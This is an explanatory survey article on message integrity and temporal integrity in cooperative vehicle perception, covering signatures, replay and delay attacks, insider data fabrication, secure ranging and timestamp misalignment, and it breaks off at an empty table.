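# Message integrity and temporal integrity in collaborative autonomous systems

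## Shared perception and the times attached to a message

In collaborative perception, also called cooperative or collective perception, several vehicles, robots or roadside units combine their sensor information into one picture of the surroundings. Participants exchange messages by radio, and each receiver merges the incoming information with the output of its own cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). A vehicle that brakes or pulls out because of such a message relies on the content being what the sender sent and on having the correct time for the situation it describes. An attacker can corrupt either the content or the timing without affecting the other.

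The *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025), published by SAE, an engineering society behind many vehicle standards, includes vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and infrastructure among the participants. Robots can also take part. In an experiment in *Cooperative Robotics Reinforced by Collective Perception for Traffic Moderation* (2026), a robot at a merging point held a stop gesture while a car outside its line of sight drove through the monitored stretch of road. Most of this is still experimental. In *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility*, Boban, Bazzi and colleagues (2026) report limited deployments of vehicle radio in some markets, but none on a massive scale.

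### Why vehicles share what they sense

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives two basic weaknesses of lidar as the reason for sharing perception data. Laser pulses do not pass through obstacles, and distant objects return few points. Better hardware helps with distance but not with obstacles, such as a truck parked at the corner.

An older remedy is for each vehicle to broadcast its own position and speed. Boban and colleagues point out that this works only if most vehicles carry a radio, and most pedestrians do not carry one. When vehicles and roadside units also share the objects they detect, one equipped participant can report everyone in its view, including those without a radio.

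The gain from shared perception depends heavily on where the vehicle is. Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CoInfra*, mounted 14 sensor units on light poles at the University of Waterloo in Canada and drove an automated shuttle through a roundabout that eight of them covered. They counted a nearby road user as covered when enough lidar points fell on it, with a threshold of 30 for a vehicle and 10 for a person. On the approach, the shuttle's own lidar already covered more than 98% of the relevant road users. Inside the ring, it covered only 49.3% of the vehicles about to enter, and the roadside units raised that to 100%. They also raised coverage of people waiting to cross from 45.2% to 90.1%. These runs took place in clear weather, and lidar points on an object are only a proxy for detecting it, let alone for driving well around it. Sharing helped most where the shuttle had too little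 lidar data of its own to check a message against, which is also where a wrong or outdated message would do the most damage.

### Raw data, features or object lists

A sender can share what it perceives at three stages of processing. It can send raw sensor data, such as the full set of lidar points, and let the receiver do all the detection ("early fusion"). It can send neural features, the arrays of numbers that a neural network computes while detecting objects ("intermediate fusion"). Or it can detect the objects itself and send a list of their positions, speeds, sizes and types ("late fusion").

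Raw data preserves the most information but needs the most bandwidth. *SGCP* (2026) puts it at over 100 megabits per second on each link, compared with typically less than 10 for object lists. Features are intermediate in size, but all participants need the same feature-extraction network, which is hard to arrange across competing manufacturers. *SimBEV2X* (2026) warns of a large drop in performance where the networks differ. Object lists work with any mix of sensors and models, and current standards use them. However, they discard context and, according to Boban and colleagues, are sensitive to errors in the participants' own positions.

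The choice of what data to send also affects how old the information is on arrival. Over a commercial 5G network, Ning and colleagues measured an average transmission delay of 24 ms for object lists and 44 ms for cropped lidar data. Pairs of compressed camera images took almost 2.2 seconds, long enough for a car at city speed to travel about 30 metres, and the network dropped 64% of the pairs.

### One message from sensor to plan

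For example, a roadside unit (a pole with sensors, a computer and a radio) stands at a junction. A car approaches along the side street at 15 m/s (54 km/h). A building hides the car from a second vehicle on the main road. The unit reports the car to that vehicle in an object list.

A lidar pulse hits the car at some instant, the capture time. The unit's computer then detects the car in the data and writes a time from its own clock, the timestamp, into the message. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), the European standard for such messages, prescribes one reference time for the whole message and, for every object, the difference between that reference and the object's measurement time. When a sender fuses several measurements before reporting, the per-object time is the moment to which it has predicted the object's state, so a timestamp can be correct under the standard without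 being the capture time of any measurement.

Next the unit signs the message, computing a digital signature with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that this private key signed exactly these bytes. ETSI ties each private key to a certificate that lists what its holder may send. The radio then transmits the message, and the arrival time is the moment the vehicle receives it.

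The vehicle now verifies the signature and compares the content with the certificate's permissions. If they do not match, ETSI requires it to discard the message. The same document is less strict about timing. The service may check whether received information is valid, but does not have to, and a packet's lifetime in the network can be as long as 1,000 ms, enough time for the car to travel 15 metres. A careful receiver therefore sets its own age limit to suit its speed and surroundings, and rejects anything older.

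A message that passes goes on to alignment. The vehicle converts the reported position into its own coordinates and moves the car forward to the present. Ning and colleagues do this for late messages with the simplest possible rule:

position now = reported position + velocity × (time now − time of report)

The vehicle then fuses the aligned report with its own detections. The moment it does this is the fusion time, which is later than the arrival time. In the model in *Frugal Collective Perception* (2026), received messages wait in a buffer, decoding takes longer with every reported object, and fusion takes longer as the number of local detections multiplied by the number of reported ones grows. A crowded junction therefore adds delay. The planner, the software that decides whether to pull out, works from the fused picture and normally has no access to the messages behind it.

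Field measurements give a feel for the durations. *Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments* (2025) covers 839,951 messages from 14 roadside units. On average 52.1 ms went by between capture and the finished detection, and another 28.3 ms in transmission over 5G. The receiver there was a cloud server, and a vehicle's figures would differ somewhat. With those values rounded, and 20 ms assumed for buffering and fusion, the message at the junction looks like this:

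| Term | Meaning | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Capture time | the true physical moment at which the sensor took the measurement | 0 ms |
| Timestamp | the time written in the message, read from the sender's clock | 0 ms, if that clock is right |
| Arrival time | the moment the receiver gets the message | 80 ms |
| Fusion time | the moment the receiver combines the message with its own data | 100 ms |
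| Age | fusion time minus capture time | 100 ms |
| Claimed age | fusion time minus timestamp | 100 ms, if both clocks are right |

The last two rows differ whenever a clock is wrong. The receiver can compute only the claimed age, because no device transmits the true capture time. Every device keeps time with its own oscillator, and no two run at quite the same rate. To correct for this, devices take the time from satellites, or they exchange timestamped messages and calculate the difference between their clocks from the send and receive times. In an example from *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (Han, Wang and Liwang, 2026), the sender's clock runs 10 ms behind the receiver's. A feature stamped 10.20 s appears to be 50 ms old at 10.25 s. Its real age is 40 ms, and with 25 ms of transmission still to come, it will be 65 ms old when the receiver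 can fuse it.

### What unnoticed age costs

An old message does little harm if the receiver knows how old it is. At the junction, the vehicle reads a claimed age of 100 ms, moves the car forward by 1.5 m and has it in about the right place. The trouble comes from age that the receiver does not account for. For a car at constant speed,

position error = speed × (age − age the receiver assumes)

If the vehicle treats an old report as current, its planner places the car farther from the junction than it really is. For a car approaching at 15 m/s, the error is 1.5 m if the report is 100 ms old and 7.5 m, more than the length of most cars, if it is 500 ms old.

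A receiver that knows the report's age can still misplace the car. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² after the capture, the constant-velocity rule overshoots its position by 2 cm after 100 ms and by half a metre after 500 ms. A vehicle that took the 500 ms old report as current would misplace the same car by 7 m, fourteen times the error of a vehicle that knew the age.

Correcting every message for the usual delay is not a safe substitute for measuring the actual delay. *Enhanced Cooperative Perception Through Asynchronous Vehicle to Infrastructure Framework with Delay Mitigation* (2025) compensates for a constant transmission delay of 10 ms in its simulation, but acknowledges that real delays vary and that the receiving vehicle would have to calculate the time difference on board. A vehicle at the junction that always assumed a delay of 100 ms would still misplace the car by 6 m if a message were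 500 ms old.

### Two properties and three attacker positions

Message integrity means that the content the receiver accepts is exactly what the named sender produced. Temporal integrity means that the receiver's estimate of when a message was captured, sent or received is correct within a stated bound.

At the junction, an attack on message integrity changes the reported position in transit, so the car appears 30 m further back than the unit reported. An attack on temporal integrity delays the message without changing it. If the attacker holds the report for 400 ms, the vehicle fuses it at an age of 500 ms but treats it as current, so its estimate of the car's position is off by 7.5 m. The signature is still valid because the unit did sign the message. If both clocks are right, the timestamp is also correct, and a vehicle that used it to compute the message's claimed age would detect the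 delay.

*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes attacks that modify a message's content from those that manipulate only its timing. It includes two kinds of timing attack. A delay attack, which the paper and some others call a relay attack, holds back a genuine message and delivers it late. A replay attack sends a genuine old message again.

What an attacker can do depends on where the attacker stands:

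- **An outsider on the channel** can interfere with transmission but holds no valid key. Such an attacker can block, delay or replay messages. Any change to the content makes the signature invalid, so it succeeds only against a receiver that does not verify signatures.
- **An insider** holds a valid key, for instance by controlling a participating vehicle. Zhang and colleagues assume this position in their attacks: the attacker changes the data before the protocol's protection applies and has no need to break any cryptography. An insider at the junction could sign a false position or a false timestamp, and the signature would verify. Strictly speaking, message integrity then still holds, because the vehicle has accepted exactly what the named sender produced.
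- **An attacker on the clock** changes the time that a device reads, by interfering with its satellite signal or its synchronisation messages. This attacker may hold no key and may never touch a perception message. If the target is the roadside unit, the unit goes on signing accurate positions with wrong timestamps. If it is the vehicle, correct timestamps yield a wrong claimed age.

One attacker can occupy more than one of these positions. An outsider who also controls a clock is much more dangerous than one who can only delay messages, because the age check that would detect the delay relies on that clock.

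## Message integrity: its definition, its guarantee and its limits

### The forgery game

Cryptographers define message integrity through a game that an attacker plays against an authentication scheme. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic resources has more than a tiny chance of winning. Bellare and Rogaway's textbook chapter *Message Authentication* sets out the game for message authentication codes, or MACs. A MAC is a function that computes a short tag from a message and a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. The sender transmits the message with its tag, and the receiver recomputes the tag and accepts the message if the two tags match.

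In the game, a referee draws a key at random and hides it from the attacker. The attacker may then do two things, in any order and as often as its resources allow:

- pick a message and obtain the correct tag for it;
- submit a message M with a tag T and learn whether the receiver would accept the pair.

The attacker wins if the receiver would accept some pair (M, T) and the attacker had not already obtained a tag for M. M can be complete nonsense, because the designer of a MAC cannot know what the receiving application will make of a message. The attacker's "advantage" is its probability of winning:

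advantage = Pr[the receiver accepts a message whose tag the attacker never obtained]

The probability of forgery cannot be zero, since an attacker can always guess a tag. If tags are as unpredictable as random numbers, the probability that at least one of q guesses at a τ-bit tag succeeds is at most q/2^τ. For a million guesses at a 64-bit tag, this bound is about one in 18 trillion.

It may seem too generous to let the attacker choose which messages get a tag. But anyone can influence what a roadside unit reports simply by driving past it. Some schemes also fail only against this kind of attacker. Suppose a report consists of a position and a speed, and the tag is

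F(1, position) ⊕ F(2, speed)

where F is a keyed function with random-looking output and ⊕ (XOR) combines two strings of bits so that any string cancels itself. An attacker collects the tags for three reports: "near, fast", "near, slow" and "far, fast". Combining all three with ⊕ cancels everything except F(1, far) ⊕ F(2, slow), which is the valid tag for "far, slow", a report the unit never sent. Bellare and Rogaway use this construction to show that a scheme can be insecure even when its main ingredient, here F, is flawless.

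### Why vehicle broadcasts use signatures

With a MAC, anyone who can check a tag can also produce one, because both operations use the same key. That is acceptable between two parties who trust each other, but not for a roadside unit that broadcasts to all passing traffic, since every vehicle would need the key and could then send reports in the unit's name. A separate key for every pair of participants would prevent this, but 100 participants would need 4,950 keys, and the unit would have to attach a different tag for each receiver.

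A digital signature avoids the problem, because the public key can verify a signature but cannot produce one. Any receiver that trusts the certificate linking the public key to the unit can therefore check the same signature, even if it has had no earlier contact with the unit. A receiver can also show a signed message to a third party as evidence of who sent it. A MAC tag would prove little, because the receiver could have computed it.

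The standard definition of security for signatures comes from Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*. They complained that people had called schemes "secure" without specifying against what kind of attack, so they ranked attackers by what they can obtain and breaks by what they achieve. The most powerful attacker chooses each message to be signed based on all the signatures it already has. The least serious break is "existential forgery", which means producing a valid signature on at least one new message, even if the attacker has no control over its content. A scheme is secure only if the most powerful attacker cannot achieve even the least serious break.

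Michael Rabin's signature scheme shows how much security depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker only sees signatures on messages that others chose, forging a signature on a given message is as hard as factoring a product of two large primes, but an attacker who can choose what the owner signs can recover the private key.

### Why an old or late message is not a forgery

The attacker wins the game by producing a valid tag or signature on a message that the sender never authenticated. Someone who records the roadside unit's report and retransmits it does not win, because the sender did authenticate that message. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to passing around an authentic handwritten signature, which is not forgery.

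Bellare and Rogaway deliberately exclude replay, although they acknowledge that it can do real harm. For example, a person who can replay a bank's authenticated order to pay them $1,000 can increase their balance each time. They prefer to solve forgery first and replay separately, because protection against replay requires a receiver that keeps a record of what it has accepted. A MAC receiver without memory repeats the same calculation whenever it receives the same message-tag pair, so if it accepts the pair once, it has to accept it every time.

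A delayed message is even less like a forgery than a repeated one, because the receiver gets it only once and unchanged. The verification algorithm takes the message, the tag or signature, and a key as inputs, but not the time of arrival. A report that verifies 80 ms after capture will therefore also verify after 480 ms, or a week later if the certificate is still valid. An attacker who only delays or repeats messages has a forgery advantage of exactly zero, even against a badly designed scheme.

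A signed timestamp does not change this, since the signature proves only that the unit wrote that time in the message. Some definitions of authentication require recency, but the forgery game does not. Broader uses of "integrity" can also leave out age. *From What to How* (Sayar, Messe and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 properties under integrity, including that an attacker should not modify message content, and none concerns how old the data is.

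### Integrity for a stream of messages

Vehicles exchange streams of messages, and stronger definitions exist for streams. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre introduced "stateful" authenticated encryption in 2002, in work on the remote-login protocol SSH. Stateful means that sender and receiver remember something about earlier messages, usually a counter. Boyd, Hale and colleagues (2016), in *From Stateless to Stateful*, arrange the possible guarantees in four levels. At each level the attacker has one more way to win, so a secure scheme has to prevent one more kind of interference. The sender includes a sequence number n in what it authenticates, and the receiver checks it:

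| Level | New way for the attacker to win | Receiver's check on n | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the receiver accepts a forged message | none | DTLS, a protocol for connections that may lose packets |
| 2 | the receiver accepts a message twice | n is not a number it has already accepted | the Authentication Header of IPsec |
| 3 | the receiver accepts messages out of order | n is larger than every number so far | Wi-Fi (IEEE 802.11) |
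| 4 | the receiver accepts a message after a gap | n is exactly one more than the last number | TLS, which protects web traffic |

Boyd and colleagues prove that numbering the messages is enough to achieve the higher levels. An attacker's chance of breaking a higher level is at most its chance of forging a message in the basic scheme, plus its chance of finding two different pairs of number and message that produce the same encoded string. If the sender puts a fixed-length number in front of each message, no such pairs exist.

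Level 4 suits web connections better than communication between vehicles at a road junction. In Boyd and colleagues' construction, a receiver that detects a gap rejects all later messages, so a vehicle would lose its shared perception after the first lost radio packet. Level 3 tolerates losses but does not report them. In 2003, Kohno, Palacio and Black proposed a compromise in which the receiver detects the gap and keeps accepting messages.

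These definitions also assume one sender and one receiver with a common history. A vehicle that has just reached the junction has no history with the roadside unit. If an attacker sends it a report recorded five minutes earlier, the vehicle cannot tell whether the report's number is repeated or out of order, so the report passes the checks at levels 2 and 3.

Counters can also fail in practice. Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023) found in *Terrapin Attack* that SSH, the protocol for which the stateful definition was developed, no longer met it in three widely used encryption modes. Encryption algorithms and mitigations added to SSH over the years had made it possible for an attacker to delete messages from the start of a stream without either side noticing.

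Even a flawless level 4 scheme places no limit on delay. Let u be the number of messages sent so far and v the number received. When message v arrives, the attacker wins at level 4 if

u < v, or message v as received ≠ message v as sent

Suppose the roadside unit sends ten reports per second, and an attacker holds each one for 400 ms before passing it on in the original order. By the time the vehicle receives report v, the unit has sent about v + 4 reports, so u is not smaller than v. The reports also match, so neither condition holds, and neither would hold even if the delay were an hour. At level 4, the receiver always has a correct beginning of the sender's stream, but the receiver can be any distance behind the sender.

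A constant delay is also hard to notice from the reports alone. Every message is late by the same amount, so the car still appears to move smoothly from one report to the next, at the speed the unit measured.

### Signed but false

In the forgery game, anything the key holder authenticates counts as genuine, so an insider's false report passes verification. The receiver learns who made the report but not whether it is true.

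Special hardware might extend the guarantee back towards the sensor. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, could run the perception software and prevent the vehicle's owner from tampering with it. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2023 study of data fabrication, consider this difficult to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as power consumption.

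Their own experiments measured what one insider can do to a nearby victim. They prepared 300 simulated scenarios in which the attacker tries to add a non-existent vehicle to the victim's fused picture and 300 in which it tries to erase a real one. Each scenario had three to five cooperating vehicles and a target within 30 m of the victim. The success rates depended on what the vehicles shared:

| Shared data | False vehicle added | Real vehicle erased |
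|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Neural features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists | 98.7% | 0.3% |

With object lists, the format in current standards, an attacker can add a vehicle with one false entry. Erasing a vehicle almost never works, because it remains listed as long as any honest participant reports it. The criterion for a successful addition was lenient, since the victim only had to detect something that overlapped the chosen spot at all.

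The false data also arrived on time. Preparing it took 89 ms on average, less than one 100 ms lidar cycle, and the attacker did this work a cycle ahead. A receiver that checked the age of every message would have found nothing wrong.

For more realistic data, Zhang and colleagues drove three equipped cars around Mcity, a mock town for vehicle tests at the University of Michigan. They recorded eight scenarios and later ran the attacks on the recordings, so no car was in danger or reacted on the road. In a right-turn scenario, the false vehicle appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped for it. In a merging scenario, the attack erased an approaching car for 45 frames. The car reappeared in the last five frames, too late for Apollo, which reported a collision.

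### Checking content against other vehicles

Cryptography cannot expose a lying insider, so Zhang and colleagues propose comparing each vehicle's claims with what other vehicles see. In their detector, every vehicle shares a map that divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas. The receiver looks for places that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied. It then compares the merged map with the fused detections. A detected vehicle in free space suggests that someone added it, and an occupied area with no detection suggests that someone erased an object.

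The detector's headline result is that it finds 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate below 3%. In the detailed results, detection rates for the four new attacks on raw data and features are lower, at 81% to 84%, and the false positive rate for erasing objects from raw lidar data is 5.6%. On the Mcity recordings, the detector raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking.

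The method works only if at least one honest vehicle can see the area in question. This was rarely a problem near the victim in the simulations, where honest maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 m. The detector's dependence on timing is a greater concern. Vehicles scan at different moments, so the receiver has to estimate where each occupied area would be at a common time before it compares maps. Zhang and colleagues tested this alignment by delaying each lidar frame by 100 ms with a probability of one half. With false positives below 5%, the detector found 60% of added objects and 40% of erased ones with alignment, compared with 35% and 15% without it. The alignment relies on timestamps, so an attacker who can falsify them could probably also weaken the check on content.

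An insider can also adapt to the detector. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) retested the detector on the same simulated scenarios. Against the original attack for adding vehicles, it succeeded 83.5% of the time, close to the 2023 result. Against an attacker that chose where and when to place the false vehicle, its success rate fell to 32.0% and its false positive rate rose to 9.1%. The attacker chose using the maps that vehicles share for the detector, which show the areas the group sees poorly. The detector's success rate against attacks that erase objects fell less, from 90.1% to 78.2%. The detector still performed far better than the other three defences they tested, which stopped only 12% to 21% of the original attacks.

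### Small shifts and driving decisions

Adding or erasing a whole vehicle creates a large contradiction that a detector can find. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026) examines an insider that instead shifts a real vehicle's position in the victim's fused picture by at most half a metre per frame. The false and true positions overlap so much that comparing maps reveals little conflict. Over several frames, however, the victim's tracking software interprets the shifts as sideways movement, and its prediction software then forecasts a lane change. The victim may brake for a car that is staying in its lane or, if the shifts are in the opposite direction, fail to brake for one that is in its way.

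The targets here are close to the victim and usually visible to its own sensors. A vehicle could in principle ignore what others report about such objects, but Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider it an open problem to do this reliably while still benefiting from reports about hidden objects.

They tested four perception models that fuse neural features on simulated traffic, and one of them also on recordings from real vehicles. In single frames, with shifts of 0.5 to 2 m, the victim's detection overlapped the false position well in 73% to 94% of cases. For the driving scenarios, they used three of the four models and attacked three consecutive frames. They counted a case as dangerous if the target's predicted path came within 3 m of the victim. This happened in 19% to 50% of cases in simulated traffic, depending on the perception model and on what the attacker knew about the victim's prediction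 software, and in 7% to 11% of cases on the real recordings, or three to five out of about 45. The average predicted minimum distance fell by less than a metre in every setting. The attack evidently depends on favourable traffic, and the figure of "up to 50%" in the paper's summary comes from simulation.

Logged traffic cannot react, so they also ran the attack in a driving simulator where the victim perceived, planned and braked continuously. Shifting a neighbouring car into the victim's lane caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads and cut the victim's speed by 52% within a second on average. Shifting a stopped vehicle out of the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst of these, the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h 0.1 seconds before impact. The percentages are rough because there were so few runs, but they show that shifts of half a metre can affect the victim's braking.

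Older defences detected few of the scenario attacks. With thresholds that flagged 5% of clean cases, the 2023 map comparison detected 5% to 13% of the attacks. Two detectors that look for anomalies across the whole set of shared features detected 4% to 9%, about the rate expected by chance. The attack changes well under 1% of those features, so its effect is too small to stand out across the whole set.

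Zhang, Zhang and Mao's own detector compares only the features around objects that could affect the victim's driving. It found 58% to 84% of the scenario attacks in simulated traffic and about half of those on real recordings. It mostly detects the attacker amplifying its false features to outweigh those of honest vehicles. They describe this as a trade-off for the attacker, who can avoid detection by not amplifying but then moves the target less reliably. Their single-frame results on real recordings suggest that this loss of reliability is modest. Without amplification, the attack's success rate fell from 76% to 58%, while the detection rate fell from 80.5% to 9%, not far above the 5% rate of false alarms.

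## Temporal integrity: its definition and its parts

### Neither advanced nor delayed

The term "message temporal integrity" comes from secure ranging, in which two devices calculate the distance between them from the travel time of radio signals. Radio waves cover about 30 cm per nanosecond, so a signal that arrives 10 ns late seems to have travelled 3 m farther than it did. Earlier protocols stopped attackers from making two devices seem closer together, but not from making them seem farther apart. In *Secure Ranging With Message Temporal Integrity*, Tippenhauer, Rasmussen and Čapkun (2009) proposed the first ranging protocol that could detect such delays and formally defined message temporal integrity as a property concerning both the delay and the advancement of messages.

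Tippenhauer, Rasmussen and Capkun (2016), in *Physical-Layer Integrity for Wireless Messages*, widened the idea. An attacker can change when a signal arrives, how strong it is or what angle it comes from, all without touching the data. Data integrity still holds in these cases, so they introduced "physical-layer message integrity" for the absence of such changes. Message temporal integrity is the part that concerns time. Informally, a message has it if nobody advanced or delayed it in transmission. With a small allowance ε for measurement error, that means

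|arrival time − (sending time + undisturbed travel time)| ≤ ε

For shared perception, this condition is both too narrow and too strict. It covers only transmission, so it leaves out the 50 ms or so that the roadside unit at the junction spends detecting the car, and the possibility that the unit writes the wrong time in the message. It is too strict because any delay violates it, even one the receiver knows about. A vehicle that knows a report is 400 ms late can still correctly work out when the lidar pulse hit the car, and fusion depends on that capture time.

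### Codes that protect the arrival time

In 2020, Leu and colleagues introduced Message Time of Arrival Codes, or MTACs, to state formally what a secure measurement of arrival time requires. *Location Estimation and Recovery using 5G Positioning* (2023) compares them to MACs: a MAC protects a message's content, and an MTAC protects its arrival time. An MTAC also has the same three algorithms as a MAC:

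- **Key generation** draws a secret key for the sender and receiver.
- **Encoding** turns the key and the message into a physical signal, where a MAC would produce a tag made of bits.
- **Verification** uses the key to examine the received signal and decides whether to accept its arrival time.

Ultra-wideband radio (UWB), which some cars use for digital keys, works in roughly this way. *Secure Ranging with IEEE 802.15.4z HRP UWB* (Luo, Kalkanli and colleagues, 2023) describes a mode in which a 128-bit key determines a random-looking sequence of positive and negative pulses, each about 2 ns long. The receiver has the same key, so it can search for that sequence.

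In the advancement game, the attacker observes the signal as the sender transmits it and may add any signal of its own. It wins if the receiver accepts an arrival time that is too early by more than a small margin Δ. Luo and colleagues call a receiver secure only if

Pr[the receiver accepts the estimate η, given that η < τ₀ − Δ] ≤ ρ

where τ₀ is the true arrival time and ρ is a small probability chosen in advance. This must hold against every attack that respects causality, meaning that whatever the attacker transmits before a given pulse cannot depend on that pulse or any later one.

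Nothing travels faster than light, so the attacker cannot get the genuine signal to the receiver early. It has to guess each pulse and transmit it before seeing the original. For a ranging protocol that exchanges b secret bits one at a time, Tippenhauer and Capkun (2012), in *UWB-based Secure Ranging and Localization*, put the chance of guessing them all correctly at 2^−b, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

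Unpredictable pulses alone are not enough, because the receiver has to estimate the arrival time from a noisy signal full of echoes. Luo and colleagues show that a receiver design assumed in earlier studies can accept a false early arrival even if the attacker predicts none of the pulses. They prove that a different design meets the bound.

Long symbols create another weakness. Bluetooth's ranging system uses a much narrower frequency band than UWB, so each of its symbols lasts much longer. Anliker, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of Time-of-Arrival Estimation via Cross-Correlation under Narrow-Band Conditions*, found that an attacker can reshape these symbols in transit so that the receiver's estimate comes out early. Their starting point is the approximation

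x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + Δt · x′(t)

The left side is the signal a moment later, which the attacker would have to predict. The right side uses only the signal's present value and slope. In simulation, the attack shortened measured distances by up to 18 m, even though the attacker knew none of the symbols. The signal still travels no faster than light, but the receiver estimates its arrival time as too early.

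An error of 18 m matters a great deal for a car key, but the corresponding time is negligible for perception, because light covers 18 m in 60 ns and a car at 15 m/s moves less than a thousandth of a millimetre in that time. To advance a signed report by more than its normal transmission time, an attacker would need a valid signature on a report that the unit has not signed yet, which is a forgery. The forgery game therefore already covers the only kind of advancement that could matter much at the junction, but it does not cover delay.

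Reversing the inequality gives the delay game, in which the attacker wins if the receiver accepts an arrival time later than τ₀ + Δ. The attacker doesn't have to guess anything, since it can record the genuine signal and retransmit it. But the original also reaches the receiver, which can search backwards from the late copy and find it, so the attacker has to erase every trace of the original. *UWB-ED* (Singh, Leu and colleagues, 2019) presents a scheme for detecting delays that makes this difficult. The scheme gives the pulses random polarities and hides them among empty slots in a secret order, so an attempt to cancel a pulse has an even chance of amplifying it instead. The receiver compares the energy in the slots where it expects pulses with the energy in the others, and any excess is evidence of an earlier original. With suitable settings, an attacker succeeds less than 0.016% of the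 time.

The defences also differ in what they assume about the channel. Protection against advancement can still work when an attacker controls the channel completely, because the attacker cannot predict secret pulses. Protection against delay requires some of the original signal to reach the receiver, so Singh and colleagues assume that the attacker can add signals but cannot block the original with an obstacle. They also reject any measured distance greater than the devices' radio range, because beyond that range a receiver would pick up only the attacker's copy.

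These codes would help little at the junction. If the report travels through a 5G network, the vehicle never receives the roadside unit's own transmission, so it has no original to look for. The unit also shares no secret key with passing vehicles. *Location Estimation and Recovery using 5G Positioning* notes that existing MTAC designs protect against external attackers, which is enough for a car and its key because both belong to the same system. Vehicles with different owners must also consider insiders. The codes also depend on reliable clocks. Anliker, Camurati and Čapkun (2023) point out in *Time for Change* that the MTAC framework does not consider attackers who manipulate the devices' time references. By changing only the carrier frequency of a reply, they made two commercial devices 10 m apart measure a distance of zero.

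### How perception research models time

Fusion software has to combine measurements that describe the same moment, and researchers have modelled this mostly for cameras and lidar inside one vehicle. In the model of Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, all sensors should sample at common times t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on. Sensor j misses the time tᵢ by a sampling offset ε:

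actual sampling time of sensor j = tᵢ + εⱼ(tᵢ)

The attacker delays packets on the vehicle's internal network but leaves their contents and authentication intact. A delayed packet has the same effect as a badly timed sample, because the fusion algorithms combine whatever data they receive at each step. These algorithms are trained on recordings in which every frame is complete and on time, and they have no built-in way to handle misaligned data. Another component must align the data first, for example by using timestamps, and the threat model also includes attackers who then manipulate the clocks.

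The sampling offset measures how far each sensor deviates from the schedule. If the camera and lidar are both 100 ms late, both have an offset, but they are still synchronized with each other, so the fused picture is consistent but old. If only the lidar is late, the picture combines data from two different moments.

In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues distinguish between the capture time u and the timestamp t. The alignment rule they study, which is common in the robot software framework ROS 2, has access only to t. It pairs each camera frame with the lidar scan with the nearest timestamp, and accepts the pair if the timestamps differ by no more than the alignment tolerance. Their attack, DejaVu, makes the rule pair measurements from different moments without changing the sensor data.

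In one of their examples, a lidar scan captured at 163 ms has a timestamp of 183 ms. Suppose the software pairs it with a camera frame that really dates from 183 ms and fuses the two at 200 ms. DejaVu's four quantities are then:

- **Clock offset:** |t − u|, which is 20 ms for the lidar and zero for the camera.
- **Reported misalignment:** |t(camera) − t(lidar)|, which is zero.
- **True misalignment:** |u(camera) − u(lidar)|, which is 20 ms.
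- **Age:** fusion time − u, which is 37 ms for the lidar and 17 ms for the camera.

The rule checks only the reported misalignment, which looks perfect here. By the triangle inequality,

true misalignment ≤ reported misalignment + the two clock offsets

Shahriar and colleagues used a tolerance of 100 ms in their test network. If both clock offsets are at most 1 ms, accepted measurements can be no more than 102 ms apart. If an attacker can make the offsets arbitrarily large, the tolerance does not limit how far apart accepted measurements can be.

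"Clock offset" is a slightly misleading name for |t − u|. Even a device with a perfect clock has such an offset if someone forges its timestamps, or if its software stamps the data when sending it rather than when capturing it.

These formulas also work for a roadside unit and a vehicle, but their assumptions do not hold there. Shahriar and colleagues assume that without an attack, fusion follows capture almost immediately, so ages are close to zero. Clocks inside a vehicle often have to agree to within a microsecond. At the junction, an age of 100 ms is normal, and the two clocks belong to different owners. Han and colleagues, who study messages between vehicles, therefore include both communication delay and residual clock error in a feature's age on delivery.

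*SafeCoop*, by Gao and colleagues, also models messages between vehicles, but its model has no clocks. Time advances in numbered steps, and a buffer stores every message that a participant has sent so far. A delay attack replaces the latest message with an older one from the buffer, while a replay attack delivers an older message in addition to the latest. For example, if the roadside unit has just sent report 10, the vehicle might receive only report 6 under a delay attack, but both 6 and 10 under a replay attack.

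Gao and colleagues define content spoofing as any case where the received message differs from the one sent. Read literally, this definition also covers a delay attack, since report 6 differs from report 10. But report 6 is in the buffer, while a spoofed report is not. A valid signature shows that a report is in the buffer, but not that it is the latest.

Substitution is harder for the attacker than addition, because the attacker must also stop the current message from getting through. *Spectrum-Flexible Secure Broadcast Ranging* (2020) describes the same difficulty in ranging. The devices would detect a simple replay by checking for duplicates, so an attacker who wants to cause a delay has to block the original and replay the recording at the same time.

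### Six parts of temporal integrity

MTACs formalise the arrival time of a signal, *SafeCoop* formalises which of the sender's messages the receiver gets, and the sampling offset describes departures from a common schedule. DejaVu's quantities describe timestamps, alignment and age. Together these models suggest six requirements, and a system can fail any one of them while meeting the other five.

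The table gives examples of this for the junction. In these examples, the unit sends a report every 100 ms, and the vehicle normally pairs each report with a scan from the vehicle's own lidar taken at about the same moment. The age limit is 300 ms, the alignment tolerance is 100 ms, and arrival times and timestamps may be wrong by up to 10 ms.

| Part | Test | Example that fails only this test |
|---|---|---|
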